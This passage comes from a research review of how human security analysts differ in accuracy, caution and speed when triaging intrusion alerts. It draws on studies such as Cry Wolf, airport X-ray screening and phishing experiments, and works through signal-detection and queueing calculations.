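Alerts clearly differ in difficulty, but the correction treats them all as equally hard. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an experiment on an AI assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, participants working without the assistant correctly classified 92% of the harmless activity that the detection software had correctly left unflagged, but none of the harmless activity it had wrongly flagged. In Cole's study, average accuracy was 0.89 on the least severe alerts, such as failed logins, and 0.52 on medium-severity alerts, such as port scans.

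Accuracy in judging emails also depends on the emails. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) had 30 people sort the same 146 workplace emails into phishing and legitimate. Participants spotted 88% of the phishing emails about surveys and prizes but only 42% of those about physical access to buildings. Suspicious features such as links and urgent wording made phishing emails easier to identify but legitimate ones harder, with each extra feature cutting the odds of a correct answer on a legitimate email by about a third.

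The correction removes too much when some alerts are harder than others. Suppose half the attacks in a test are so obvious that everyone catches them and the other half so obscure that nobody does. Everyone would score exactly 50%, with no sampling noise, but the correction would still subtract some. So when everyone in a group judges the same alerts, as in Cry Wolf, the real spread is probably a little larger than the table shows.

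Assuming that all attacks are equally difficult understates the between-person spread in hit rates, by an amount that depends on how much their difficulty varies. Roden and Layman calculated a difficulty index for each alert, the share of participants who judged it correctly, so a high value means an easy alert. The index ran from 0.29 to 1.00 in the first group (SD 0.22) and from 0.16 to 1.00 in the second (SD 0.20). If the attacks varied in difficulty about as much as the alerts in general, allowing for this raises the between-person spread only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18 in the first group and from 0.19 to 0.21 in the second.

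Roden and Layman also calculated a discrimination index for each alert. They took the number of correct answers among the seven people in a group with the highest overall scores, subtracted the number among the seven with the lowest, and divided by seven. An index of 1 means that all of the top seven and none of the bottom seven judged the alert correctly. Roden and Layman cite a textbook rule that an index above 0.40 is good. In the first group 24 of the 50 alerts met this standard, and in the second group 27 did. Most of the others were easy alerts that nearly everyone got right.

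The index gives another check on whether the differences are real, because its average over all 50 alerts equals the gap in percent correct between the top seven and the bottom seven. That gap was 30 percentage points in the first group and 41 in the second. If everyone had been equally able, luck alone would have produced a gap of about 14 points.

At least one alert in each group had an index of −0.29, which means that two more weak performers than strong ones judged it correctly. Roden and Layman describe such alerts as misleading, but warn that the index is sensitive to chance with only seven strong and seven weak performers. An alert that doesn't distinguish strong performers from weak ones at all could easily score −0.29.

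A few alerts, seven in the first group and two in the second, were hard for both strong and weak performers. Two of these showed travel between European cities in an almost impossibly short time, yet the answer key classed them as harmless. Roden and Layman suspect that participants escalated them to be safe. That might be reasonable in a real security operations centre, so these "errors" may be due to the answer key as much as to the participants.

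The difficulty of the alerts also affects how much analysts can differ. The second group's between-person spread is only about 0.02 on the two easy attacks in the earlier answer key, compared with 0.19 on the seven attacks in the later key. No single figure therefore describes how much analysts differ, and a test made up of obvious attacks will make almost any group look uniform.

### Would the same people do well again?

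The correction removes luck within a single session, but it can't show whether the same people would do best next month or with another type of alert. Cry Wolf used one type of alert and took about an hour. Rankings may also change between workplaces, since Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowing the particular network mattered more than general expertise.

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. The table implies a reliability of 0.84 for the first group's hit rates in Cry Wolf and 0.60 for the second's. The nearest published figure for a security judgement comes from phishing. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, gave 150 psychology students 40 emails and asked whether they would keep each one, delete it or look for more information. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability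 from how well people's results on different items agree, was 0.80 for the phishing emails and 0.81 for the genuine ones, though this study too used a single test.

The best comparison for repeated tests is airport X-ray screening. Like first-line analysts, screeners make many quick decisions about items that are nearly all harmless, and researchers have studied the reliability of screeners' scores since at least 2004.

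The closest thing to a proper retest used untrained volunteers. In *XRIndex* (Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues, 2015), 93 people looked for threats in X-ray images of hand luggage, then judged the same images again about three weeks later. Scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.72 for percent correct, 0.62 for sensitivity (d′) and 0.56 for response bias (c). Noise in both sessions lowers these correlations, so the underlying abilities were probably more stable than the figures suggest. However, some people may have remembered particular images, which could have raised the correlations.

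Data from working screeners cover longer periods. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images screeners see during normal shifts. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 74 screeners of hold baggage for 16 months. Over the whole period, screeners' hit rates on odd days correlated at 0.94 with their hit rates on even days. Their hit rates in the first eight months correlated at 0.75 with those in the next eight.

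Both comparisons set about eight months of data against another eight, so sampling noise should affect them about equally. The lower figure therefore suggests that some screeners improved or declined relative to their colleagues, though most of the ranking stayed the same. Correlations were weaker for 333 screeners of cabin baggage, at most 0.58. Nearly all of them caught almost every projected threat, which left little room for differences. Their results also agreed less between odd and even days than between successive months, the opposite of the pattern for hold baggage.

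The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1.2 million projected threats and 728 professional screeners over four years at one European airport. It split each screener's results into random halves and correlated the two. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which the paper describes as adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, took about 100 threats per person. The number needed rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth, by which time the average hit rate had risen and the real differences between screeners had shrunk.

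A Cry Wolf test would need only about 11 attacks to reach the same reliability, because its participants differed from one another much more than professional screeners do, and it takes fewer observations to rank people who are further apart. The average hit rate at the airport in the first half-year was between 0.79 and 0.90. With that average, a reliability of 0.7 and 93 threats, the noise formula gives a between-person spread of 0.05 or 0.06, about a third of the Cry Wolf figure.

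This is a serious reason not to apply the students' spread to professionals. Airports select and certify their screeners, the software immediately shows them whether they caught a projected threat, and European rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls too low. These measures should make screeners more alike. Analysts are subject to fewer of them. Layman and Roden withheld feedback from their participants partly because analysts in real jobs rarely get it. The spread within a professional security team could therefore fall anywhere between that of the screeners and that of the students.

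The differences between screeners were small, but they helped predict detection of real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher for each additional SD in a screener's hit rate on projected threats.

X-ray screening is an imperfect stand-in for alert triage. A screener searches a picture for objects of known types, while an analyst combines written evidence with knowledge of a network, so the two skills may not be equally stable. The studies of working screeners also measured only hit rates, so a screener who was just more willing to report threats would have looked consistently good. Using d′ doesn't fully correct for this. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual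 inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 screeners to report threats more readily, and the screeners' d′ fell even though their ability presumably hadn't changed. Part of the stability in d′ that Rusconi and colleagues found may therefore reflect consistent response bias.

Some of the reliability figures are also inflated. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 to 0.93 for a test of 128 X-ray images, both before and after training. But each bag appeared twice, once for four seconds and once for eight. People tend to give the same answer to the same bag, which raises alpha without showing that they would do equally well on new bags.

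### Ability or effort?

The students in Cry Wolf may have differed more in effort, or in whether they understood the instructions, than in ability. Everyone received course credit or a raffle ticket regardless of performance, so they had little to gain from a good score. High reliability does not rule this out, because a student who clicks at random throughout the test is consistently bad, and a few such students would raise the measured reliability by widening the real gap between people.

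The evidence on how hard participants tried is mixed. Only one participant failed the check for careless clicking, and even the fastest took about nine seconds per alert. On a workload questionnaire, participants rated mental demand highest of the six aspects. But the lowest scores in the two groups were 50% and 48% correct, about what guessing would produce.

However, a few people guessing would not explain much of the spread. If three of the 25 people in the first group had guessed and had hit rates of 0.50, leaving them out would reduce the between-person spread from 0.17 to 0.15. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the lowest hit rate, 0.31, because random answers would rarely produce a rate that low. That participant probably dismissed most alerts, either out of caution about escalating or because of a misunderstanding.

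Misunderstandings are harder to rule out. Four of the alerts that the first group found too hard involved mobile phones, and Roden and Layman suggest that participants had missed or forgotten the line about phones abroad, which comes near the end of the written guidance. Someone who missed that line would get similar alerts wrong throughout the session. These errors would still appear as a real difference between analysts after the noise correction, even though a supervisor could quickly clear up the misunderstanding.

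Cole's false-alarm rates are the best evidence that effort and misunderstanding do not explain all of the spread. The participants had at least a year of experience with intrusion detection systems. Cole showed each participant how to investigate and classify an alert, then gave them five minutes to practise. The between-person spread was still 0.18, about the same as in the first Cry Wolf group. One participant dismissed every alert and may not have been trying, but the spread is 0.16 without that person.

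## Do analysts differ in how readily they escalate an alert?

Analysts almost certainly differ in how readily they escalate, but no study of alert triage appears to have published response bias (c) for individual analysts. The averages and standard deviations in Cry Wolf allow a rough estimate of how much analysts differ, and research on other kinds of screening offers a comparison. Both suggest that differences in caution are large enough to be mistaken for differences in skill.

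### Equal skill, different results

Suppose two analysts judge the same 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are attacks. They have the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.5) and differ only in their thresholds for escalating an alert.

| | Ready analyst (c = −0.65) | Reluctant analyst (c = +0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 92% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 46% | 12% |
| Attacks missed, out of 50 | 4 | 19 |
| Harmless alerts escalated, out of 950 | about 435 | about 113 |

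Anyone who reviewed the missed attacks would think the reluctant analyst much weaker. The senior colleague who investigates the escalations might disagree, because only about one in ten of the ready analyst's escalations is a real attack, compared with one in five of the reluctant analyst's. Teaching the reluctant analyst to recognise attacks would be the wrong way to reduce the misses, because both analysts recognise attacks equally well.

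### What the best threshold depends on

An analyst should escalate an alert when dismissing it would do more expected harm than escalating it. The harm from a miss is how much worse it is to dismiss an attack than to catch it. The harm from a false alarm is mostly the time somebody spends investigating a harmless alert.

The strength of the evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often attacks produce evidence of that strength than harmless alerts do. If p is the prevalence, the odds that the alert is an attack are [p/(1−p)] × likelihood ratio. Escalating is therefore worthwhile when

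[p/(1−p)] × likelihood ratio × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm.

At the best threshold the two sides are equal, which gives

**likelihood ratio = [(1−p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss].**

When the two evidence curves are normal with equal spread, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold equals d′ × c, so the best c is the logarithm of the best ratio divided by d′. At 5% prevalence, (1−p)/p is 19. If the two errors are equally serious, the best c for an analyst with a d′ of 1.5 is ln(19) ÷ 1.5, or 1.96. The table shows how the best c changes as misses become more serious.

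| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −0.65 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 200 | −1.57 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

If a missed attack is only as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to let eight out of nine attacks through. The ready analyst's threshold is the right one if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reluctant analyst's is right if it is 10 times as bad. Both analysts could therefore be acting sensibly, given different beliefs about how bad a miss is.

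People in the field disagree strongly about whether false alerts or missed attacks are worse. Roden writes that the industry accepts large numbers of false alerts because rechecking harmless activity is better than missing an attack. But Craig Rowland, chief executive of the software vendor Sandfly Security, calls false positives "much worse than false negatives". Rowland was talking about configuring detection software, but the reasoning also applies to analysts. Real attackers usually set off many alerts as they move through a network, so missing one alert may do little harm if someone catches a later one in time.

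The instructions in Cry Wolf did not say how serious a missed attack or a needless escalation would be, so participants had to decide for themselves. One participant in the group that saw few attacks told the experimenters that only a few alerts clearly deserved escalation, but escalated many more "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

### How people respond when attacks are rare

The best threshold also rises as attacks become rarer, so an analyst who becomes more reluctant to escalate alerts on a quiet network is not necessarily making a mistake. Psychologists call this shift the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect as mostly a change of threshold. In an artificial baggage-screening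 task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, tested whether past experience of attacks affects later judgements. They trained 38 people on ten sets of 25 network events, with a new event every four seconds. Threats made up 12% of the events for 20 people and 52% for the other 18. Everyone then judged a final set with 32% threats. People trained on many threats caught 81% of the threats in this final set, while those trained on few caught 37%. Their false-alarm rates were 8% and 4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

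These averages imply a c of about 0.3 for people trained on many threats and 1.0 for people trained on few. Participants gained or lost the same amount of money for every right or wrong answer, so the two kinds of error cost the same. Given how well each group could tell threats apart, the best c in the final set was about 0.3 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The people trained on few threats were therefore far too reluctant to call something a threat, as though threats were still rare.

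People trained on few threats were also less able to tell threats from harmless events, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 2.3 for those trained on many. Participants had to work out for themselves that a threat was any event started by a user outside the company and flagged by the detection system, and people who saw few threats had fewer chances to do so. In their written explanations, they often relied on the word "malicious" in the description, which was an unreliable clue, while people trained on many threats paid attention to the flags. The experiment shows that past threat prevalence can make people differ in both caution and ability to recognize threats.

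Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested much rarer attacks. Thirty people did simulated clerical work with 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. According to Roden, participants worked at their own pace and had to spot at least 80% of the attacks in a training set before they could start. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. But each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks, far too few to estimate an individual threshold. The lower hit rate also doesn't by itself show that people became more cautious about raising the alarm, because they may instead have become worse at telling attacks from legitimate emails.

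The same problem affects an earlier Air Force experiment. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 people watch scrolling lists of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when an address and its port number matched an earlier entry. Participants caught 72% of the matches when 5% of screen updates contained one, and 83% when 20% did. Nearly all of this difference came from the faster of two display speeds, at which they caught 56% and 77%. At the slower speed, they caught 89% in both conditions. The false alarm rate was below 1%, so the researchers did not analyse false alarms.

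Speed, Wheeler and colleagues did calculate response bias in *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), using a task closer to alert triage. Participants watched video of alarms at an imaginary guarded site and judged whether each alarm was an attack. The researchers expected average bias to shift towards "no threat" as attacks became rarer, and it did. However, only 12 people took part, and the researchers concluded that the attacks were too easy to spot.

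### Why Cry Wolf seems to disagree

Layman and Roden found no significant difference in hit rates between people for whom 50% of the alerts were attacks and people for whom 14% were. This is only weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect. The mean hit rate was 9 percentage points lower in the 14% group (p = 0.098), and the false-alarm rate was about 5 points lower. Both rates fall when people raise their threshold for escalating an alert. The group averages put that threshold, measured as c, at about −0.10 at 50% prevalence and +0.12 at 14%, and an experiment with 51 people could easily fail to detect a shift that small.

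The shift was still much smaller than ideal. For someone with a d′ of 1.3, roughly the average in both groups, the best c is 1.4 higher at 14% prevalence than at 50%. This holds however bad the person thinks a miss is relative to a false alarm, because that judgment moves both thresholds by the same amount.

Several factors probably explain why participants changed so little. They got no feedback, weren't told how common attacks were, and had only 50 judgements in which to notice a pattern. An attack rate of 14% is also not very low, and Layman and Roden point out that Sawyer and Hancock saw their effect only at 1%. Unlike the people in Dutt's experiment, Cry Wolf participants had written guidance on what an attack looks like, so seeing few attacks hindered their learning less. They could also take their time. The Air Force experiment suggests that time pressure may strengthen the effect,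 but it can't fully explain it, because Sawyer and Hancock's participants also worked at their own pace.

Cry Wolf is a poor test of prevalence effects because the assignment to groups wasn't fully random and the 14% group's attacks, most of them relabelled alerts, may have been harder. That group had the higher hit rate under the original answer key. The result therefore doesn't show that triage is free of the low-prevalence effect.

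### Does an unreliable detection system change people's caution?

Research on alarms in other fields suggests that analysts can differ in how readily they escalate. Layman and Roden review experiments in which people learned that an alarm system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then responded to about that percentage of its alarms. That is rarely the best policy. If an alarm comes with no other evidence, every alarm is equally likely to be real, so the operator should respond to all of them or to none. Operators who can't check an alarm do tend towards one of those extremes. Two equally able people could therefore behave in opposite ways because of a small difference in how they weigh missing a real threat against responding to a false alarm.

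*A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (Cooke, 2019), a master's thesis at San José State University, is the one direct test with an intrusion detection system. It found no significant effect of either reliability or the type of detection system on d′. Cooke had 172 psychology students watch a simulated log of 542 events, 153 of them attacks. The simulated detection system interpreted 60%, 80% or 95% of the events correctly, and Cooke told the students its reliability beforehand. At those three levels, hit rates were 39%, 37% and 36%, and false-alarm rates were 15%, 18% and 16%.

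In the text of Cooke's thesis, the average c barely changes across the three levels of reliability (0.67, 0.63 and 0.67), but a table gives negative values, between −0.85 and −0.96. The positive values must be correct, because a positive c indicates reluctance to escalate, and people escalated fewer than half of the attacks and few of the harmless events. Calculating c from the average rates also gives values close to the positive ones.

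This null result is weak evidence about trained analysts. Cooke suspected that the task was too hard for any effect to show, and average d′ was only 0.72. Events also arrived every two or three seconds, and students had to click before the next one appeared, so a student who responded too slowly would have looked reluctant to escalate.

AI systems that give their own verdicts may change analysts' thresholds in new ways. Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, ran a randomised trial of the company's AI agent for triaging emails that users had reported as phishing. Analysts with the agent had 77% better verdict accuracy than those without it, and did not simply accept its verdicts that emails were malicious. The gain in accuracy could come from better discrimination, a better threshold or both, so this result doesn't show how the agent affected analysts' caution.

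### How much individual thresholds vary

Each analyst in Cole's study saw only two attacks, too few to estimate an individual c. With the usual correction, the analyst who dismissed every alert would have a d′ of about 1.5, and the analyst who caught both attacks but raised 25 false alarms would have one of about 0.3. These values would absurdly suggest that the analyst who escalated nothing was much better at telling attacks from false alarms. The two analysts certainly behaved very differently, whatever the cause.

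Cry Wolf allows a better estimate because its summary figures show how hit rates and false-alarm rates were related. If people differed only in caution, those who caught more attacks would also raise more false alarms, and percent correct would vary little because the two effects would mostly cancel out. If they differed only in ability, those who caught more attacks would raise fewer false alarms, and percent correct would vary widely.

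Participants probably differed in both caution and ability. In the 50% group, hit rates and false-alarm rates each had an SD of 0.19. Given those SDs, percent correct would have an SD of zero if the two rates rose exactly together, 0.13 if they were unrelated, and 0.19 if one rose exactly as the other fell. Its actual SD was 0.12, which implies a correlation of about +0.2 between the two rates.

The estimate is rough, partly because the SD of the false-alarm rates comes from Roden's original answer key and the other two SDs come from the later one. With 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.55. A similar calculation for the 14% group, allowing for the relabelled alerts, gives a correlation of about −0.4, which points more towards differences in ability.

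After removing sampling noise and assuming normal curves with equal spread, I estimate that the between-person SD in c is about 0.5 in the 50% group and 0.3 in the 14% group. In a team with a d′ of 1.5, an average c of zero and an SD in c of 0.4, an analyst one SD readier to escalate than average would escalate 87% of attacks and 36% of harmless alerts. An analyst one SD more reluctant than average would escalate 64% of attacks and 13% of harmless alerts.

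Individual scores from a fingerprint study give a similar figure. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people judged whether pairs of prints matched. Their average bias (c) was −0.24 (SD 0.36) when matches and non-matches were equally common and −0.90 (SD 0.35) when most pairs matched. Changing the prevalence moved the average by nearly twice the SD between individuals. Those SDs include some sampling noise, so the real spread was a little smaller. Trainees and novices did not differ significantly in bias, which suggests that some professional training does not by itself change people's threshold.

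Nobody seems to have measured whether an individual analyst's threshold for escalating alerts is stable. An analyst who is reluctant to escalate odd logins may be quick to escalate suspected malware, and may become more reluctant towards the end of a shift.

### Would instructions or feedback remove the differences?

If analysts differ in caution because they hold different beliefs about how serious each kind of error is and how common real intrusions are, a manager could in principle remove those differences by giving everyone the right figures. Instructions can move people's thresholds, as they did when researchers asked X-ray screeners to report threats more readily. But instructions can shift the average without bringing people closer together, and no experiment on alert triage appears to have compared the spread in c before and after such instructions.

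Telling people how common targets are may not change even their average response. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang, who told participants that targets would appear in either 50% or 10% of trials, whatever the actual rate. Error rates followed the actual prevalence, not the stated one. The participants may not have believed what they were told, and other research finds that expectations do matter alongside experience. Still, an analyst who has seen only harmless alerts for a month may not respond much to a memo about how common attacks are.

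Feedback has also had mixed results. Dutt and colleagues told participants after every training set how many hits, misses and false alarms they had made, and paid them accordingly. After ten rounds, the people trained on few threats still missed most of them. The feedback gave only totals, so participants didn't know which threats they had missed. Feedback on each decision might have worked better, particularly for learning the rule.

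Another option is to plant artificial attacks among the alerts, which makes attacks less rare and allows immediate feedback on misses. Sawyer and colleagues suggest this for network defence but warn that artificial signals also increase false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Paying people for finding targets may also help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect in visual search.

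Without such a measure, the feedback analysts get at work is likely to be one-sided. A senior colleague can quickly complain about a needless escalation, but a dismissed attack may stay hidden for months. Roden cites a 2018 study in which organisations took an average of 197 days to identify a data breach. Analysts who hear only about their false alarms will probably become more reluctant to escalate, and those with the most impatient colleagues may change the most.

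## How much does triage speed vary, and are faster analysts less accurate?

In the triage experiments, the slowest person took 2.7 to 7.4 times as long as the fastest to judge the same number of alerts. Cole found no significant correlation between an analyst's speed and accuracy, and nobody seems to have published that correlation for Cry Wolf. There is weak evidence that analysts who look up more information raise fewer false alarms. Speed matters even if it doesn't affect accuracy, because a slow analyst with a growing queue may recognise an attack only after the attacker has moved on.

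### Completion times

| Group | People | Fastest (minutes) | Slowest (minutes) | Slowest ÷ fastest | Mean (SD) | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole | 15 | 5 | 37 | 7.4 | 19.7 (10.0) | 1.6 |
| Cry Wolf, 50% attacks | 25 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 14.0 (3.5) | 1.3 |
| Cry Wolf, 14% attacks | 26 | 11.2 | 31.1 | 2.8 | 19.3 (5.6) | 1.3 |

Triage times are better compared as ratios than in minutes. In both Cry Wolf groups, the slowest person took about 2.8 times as long as the fastest, but the SD in minutes was 60% larger in the 14% group, where people tended to take longer. A logarithmic scale treats equal ratios equally, so going from 5 minutes to 10 counts the same as going from 15 to 30. It also suits times because they can't fall below zero and a few people usually take much longer than the rest.

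The last column converts the spread on a logarithmic scale back into a ratio. A factor of 1.6 means that about two thirds of people took between the typical time divided by 1.6 and the typical time multiplied by 1.6. These factors are estimates from the means and SDs that assume the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. They are more useful than the ratio of slowest to fastest, which depends on only two people and tends to grow with sample size.

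Luck probably explains little of the variation in Cole's times. Even if the time spent on each alert had an SD equal to its mean, identical analysts' total times for 40 alerts would have an SD of only about 16% of the mean. The measured SD was 50% of the mean. The experiment may have understated the variation, because nobody could finish before the last batch of alerts appeared, a little over four minutes into the session. The fastest analyst took five minutes and may have had to wait for alerts.

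Cole's analysts also had more freedom than Cry Wolf participants to choose how thorough to be, because they had to look up the evidence themselves. The person who used the tools only 20 times must have looked nothing up for at least half of the 40 alerts, while the person who used them 315 times averaged nearly eight uses per alert.

Motivation seems to have affected times in Cry Wolf. The 11 people whom Roden recruited by email or personal request averaged 23.6 minutes. The overall average was 16.7, so the students recruited through their courses must have averaged about 14.7. Most of the 11 volunteers were in the 14% group, which may partly explain why that group was slower. If all 11 were, the group's other 15 members averaged about 16 minutes, and leaving out the volunteers shrinks the gap between the groups from 5.3 minutes to about 2. Layman and Roden suggest that the 14% group was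 slower because its members saw few attacks or had to check an unreliable system more carefully.

Participants also got faster as they worked through the Cry Wolf alerts. Layman and Roden think the participants may have learned what to look for or become tired. A person's speed in a 15-minute test may therefore differ from their speed after a month on the job. In some tasks, though, people are fairly consistent. In the picture-naming study *Are Faster Participants Always Faster?*, people's speeds with and without time pressure correlated at 0.67.

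### Why taking longer should help

*Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* describes the speed-accuracy trade-off using models in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide. Stopping early saves time but makes errors more likely.

The signal detection model shows how much extra evidence should help. Suppose that each piece of evidence separates attacks from harmless alerts by d standard deviations, and that the errors in different pieces are independent. Adding up n pieces multiplies the separation by n but the standard deviation only by √n, so

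**d′ after n pieces = d × √n.**

An analyst therefore has to gather four times as much evidence to double d′. If one piece gives a d′ of 0.75, four pieces give 1.5 and sixteen give 3.0. For an analyst with a neutral threshold and equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, percent correct would rise from 65% to 77% and then 93%.

This describes what happens when one person spends more or less time on an alert. It doesn't imply that slow people are more accurate than fast people, because people also differ in how much they learn from each piece of evidence. In the table below, a skilled analyst and a weaker analyst both take ten seconds per piece, but the skilled analyst gains a d of 1.0 from each piece and the weaker analyst gains 0.6.

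| | d′ after 3 pieces (30 seconds) | d′ after 5 pieces (50 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled analyst | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Weaker analyst | 1.04 | 1.34 |

Both analysts are more accurate when they slow down. But if the skilled analyst usually stops after three pieces of evidence and the weaker one after five, the faster analyst is the more accurate of the two. A manager could therefore improve the faster analyst's accuracy by asking them to slow down, but would not get more accurate analysts by hiring slower ones.

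Other tasks also show that people can make more errors when they speed up, even though faster people are not less accurate than slower ones. In *On dueling multi-act arithmetic*, competition made people faster and slightly more prone to error, as a trade-off predicts. But among the people competing, the slower ones made more errors, with correlations of 0.43 on easy problems and 0.25 on hard ones. There was almost no correlation without competition. The faster people in the picture-naming study also tended to be more accurate.

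Comparing a person's own fast and slow periods doesn't always reveal a trade-off either. *Repeated Measures Correlation* analysed data from 11 people who each completed four blocks of visual searches, and found a within-person correlation of −0.41 between speed and accuracy. The paper seems to have measured speed as reaction time. If so, people were less accurate in the blocks where they were slower, which is the opposite of the trade-off the paper reports. People can be both slower and less accurate when a block is harder or when they are tired. An experiment that makes the same people work faster is better evidence.

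### Time, tool use and accuracy in triage

Among Cole's 15 analysts, total time had a correlation of 0.10 with percent correct (p = 0.72). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.6, so slower analysts could be noticeably more or less accurate.

Tool use had a stronger relationship with accuracy. These are the correlations in Cole's appendix:

| Tool use compared with | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
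|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 0.54 (p = 0.038) | 0.49 (p = 0.061) |
| False-alarm rate | −0.55 (p = 0.035) | −0.49 (p = 0.064) |
| Hit rate | −0.40 (p = 0.14) | −0.19 (p = 0.49) |

Cole treats the relationship with percent correct as significant. But Cole's stated rule was to use rank correlations for data that were not normally distributed, and tool use failed the test for normality (p = 0.03). By that rule, none of these correlations is significant at the usual 5% level. The results for percent correct and false alarms also count as one finding, because the two measures were almost perfectly correlated in this task. The appendix contains so many other correlations that one of this size could easily be due to chance.

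There is still good reason to expect more tool use to reduce false alarms in this task, because an attack had to match its pattern in full. An analyst who stopped after finding two matching elements would escalate many harmless alerts that another check would have ruled out, but would rarely miss an attack that way.

Analysts who used more tools also took longer (r = 0.62), but time barely predicted accuracy. Among analysts with similar tool use, the slower ones tended to be less accurate, though not significantly so (the correlations among tool use, time and accuracy imply a partial correlation of about −0.35). Perhaps some analysts were slow because they checked more, and others because they struggled to interpret what they found.

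The analyst who dismissed every alert and missed both attacks had probably looked at a fair amount of evidence before doing so. If this person had hardly used the tools, the correlation between tool use and hit rate could not have been as negative as −0.40. Cole's published means, SDs and ranges imply at least 100 uses.

Roden found that the fastest quarter of Cry Wolf participants, who finished in under 12.74 minutes, had a lower hit rate than the others but a similar false-alarm rate. Removing the nine who were in the 50% group raised that group's mean hit rate by 0.04 under the original answer key, which implies that the nine caught about 77% of attacks and the group's other 16 members about 88%. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance.

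Roden suggests that the fastest participants were more inclined to escalate because it was the safe choice. This explanation doesn't fit the results, since escalating more would have raised their hit rate. The fastest participants seem to have been worse at telling attacks from harmless alerts. All of them came from the two university courses, so the result may reflect the rushing that Roden suspected, and it is poor evidence about professionals who are fast because they are skilled.

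Experts can be both faster and more accurate than novices. According to Roden, novices in Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment took about 60 minutes on average, while experts took about 25 and identified attacks better. This compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the faster experts were more accurate than the slower ones.

Data from the Cry Wolf application could provide a better answer. Roden and Layman explain that it recorded when each participant opened and judged each alert. Other researchers can get the alerts and analysis scripts from the *Cry Wolf simulated events* repository. With the individual records, a researcher could test whether faster people were less accurate and, separately, whether each person made more errors on the alerts they judged quickly.

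### When alerts arrive faster than an analyst can judge them

Two analysts with the same d′ can detect the same attack at very different times. In Cole's task, the second attack was the last alert and arrived a little over four minutes into the session. An analyst who took the alerts in order would have reached it within a minute of its arrival if they finished in five minutes, but about 33 minutes after its arrival if they took 37.

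Delays get worse when alerts keep coming. Suppose an alert arrives every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour, and each analyst works alone and takes alerts in order. After T minutes, the wait for a new alert is

**delay = T × (seconds per alert ÷ seconds between arrivals − 1),**

or zero if the analyst keeps up. The table uses 30 seconds per alert, which was the average in Cole's study; 48 seconds, which is slower by the typical factor of 1.6; and 56 seconds, the pace of Cole's slowest analyst.

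| Seconds per alert | Alerts judged in the first hour | Alerts waiting after an hour | Delay after one hour | Delay after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 0 | none | none |
| 48 | 75 | 15 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 56 | 64 | 26 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that the average breakout time, which is how long criminal intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to a second, was 29 minutes in 2025. Attackers were 65% faster than in 2024. If the attack triggers an alert as soon as the intruder gets in, the analyst who takes 56 seconds per alert will recognise it after about 25 minutes, which leaves four minutes for somebody to investigate and respond. If the attack arrives 73 minutes into the shift, the alert will wait 29 minutes before the analyst gets to it.

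The fastest breakout CrowdStrike observed took 27 seconds, less time than the average analyst in Cole's study spent on one alert. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) use these figures to argue for automated defence, because human analysts still usually decide which alerts are real.

Small differences in speed matter most when an analyst handles alerts about as fast as they arrive. If an alert arrives every 40 seconds, an analyst who takes 39 seconds per alert keeps up, but one who takes 41 slowly falls behind. The slowest participant in Cry Wolf took about 36 seconds per alert and would have kept up. Even analysts who are fast enough have some delays when alerts arrive unevenly. If the 90 alerts an hour came at random times and an analyst needed exactly 30 seconds for each, a new alert would wait about 45 seconds on average before the analyst started on it.

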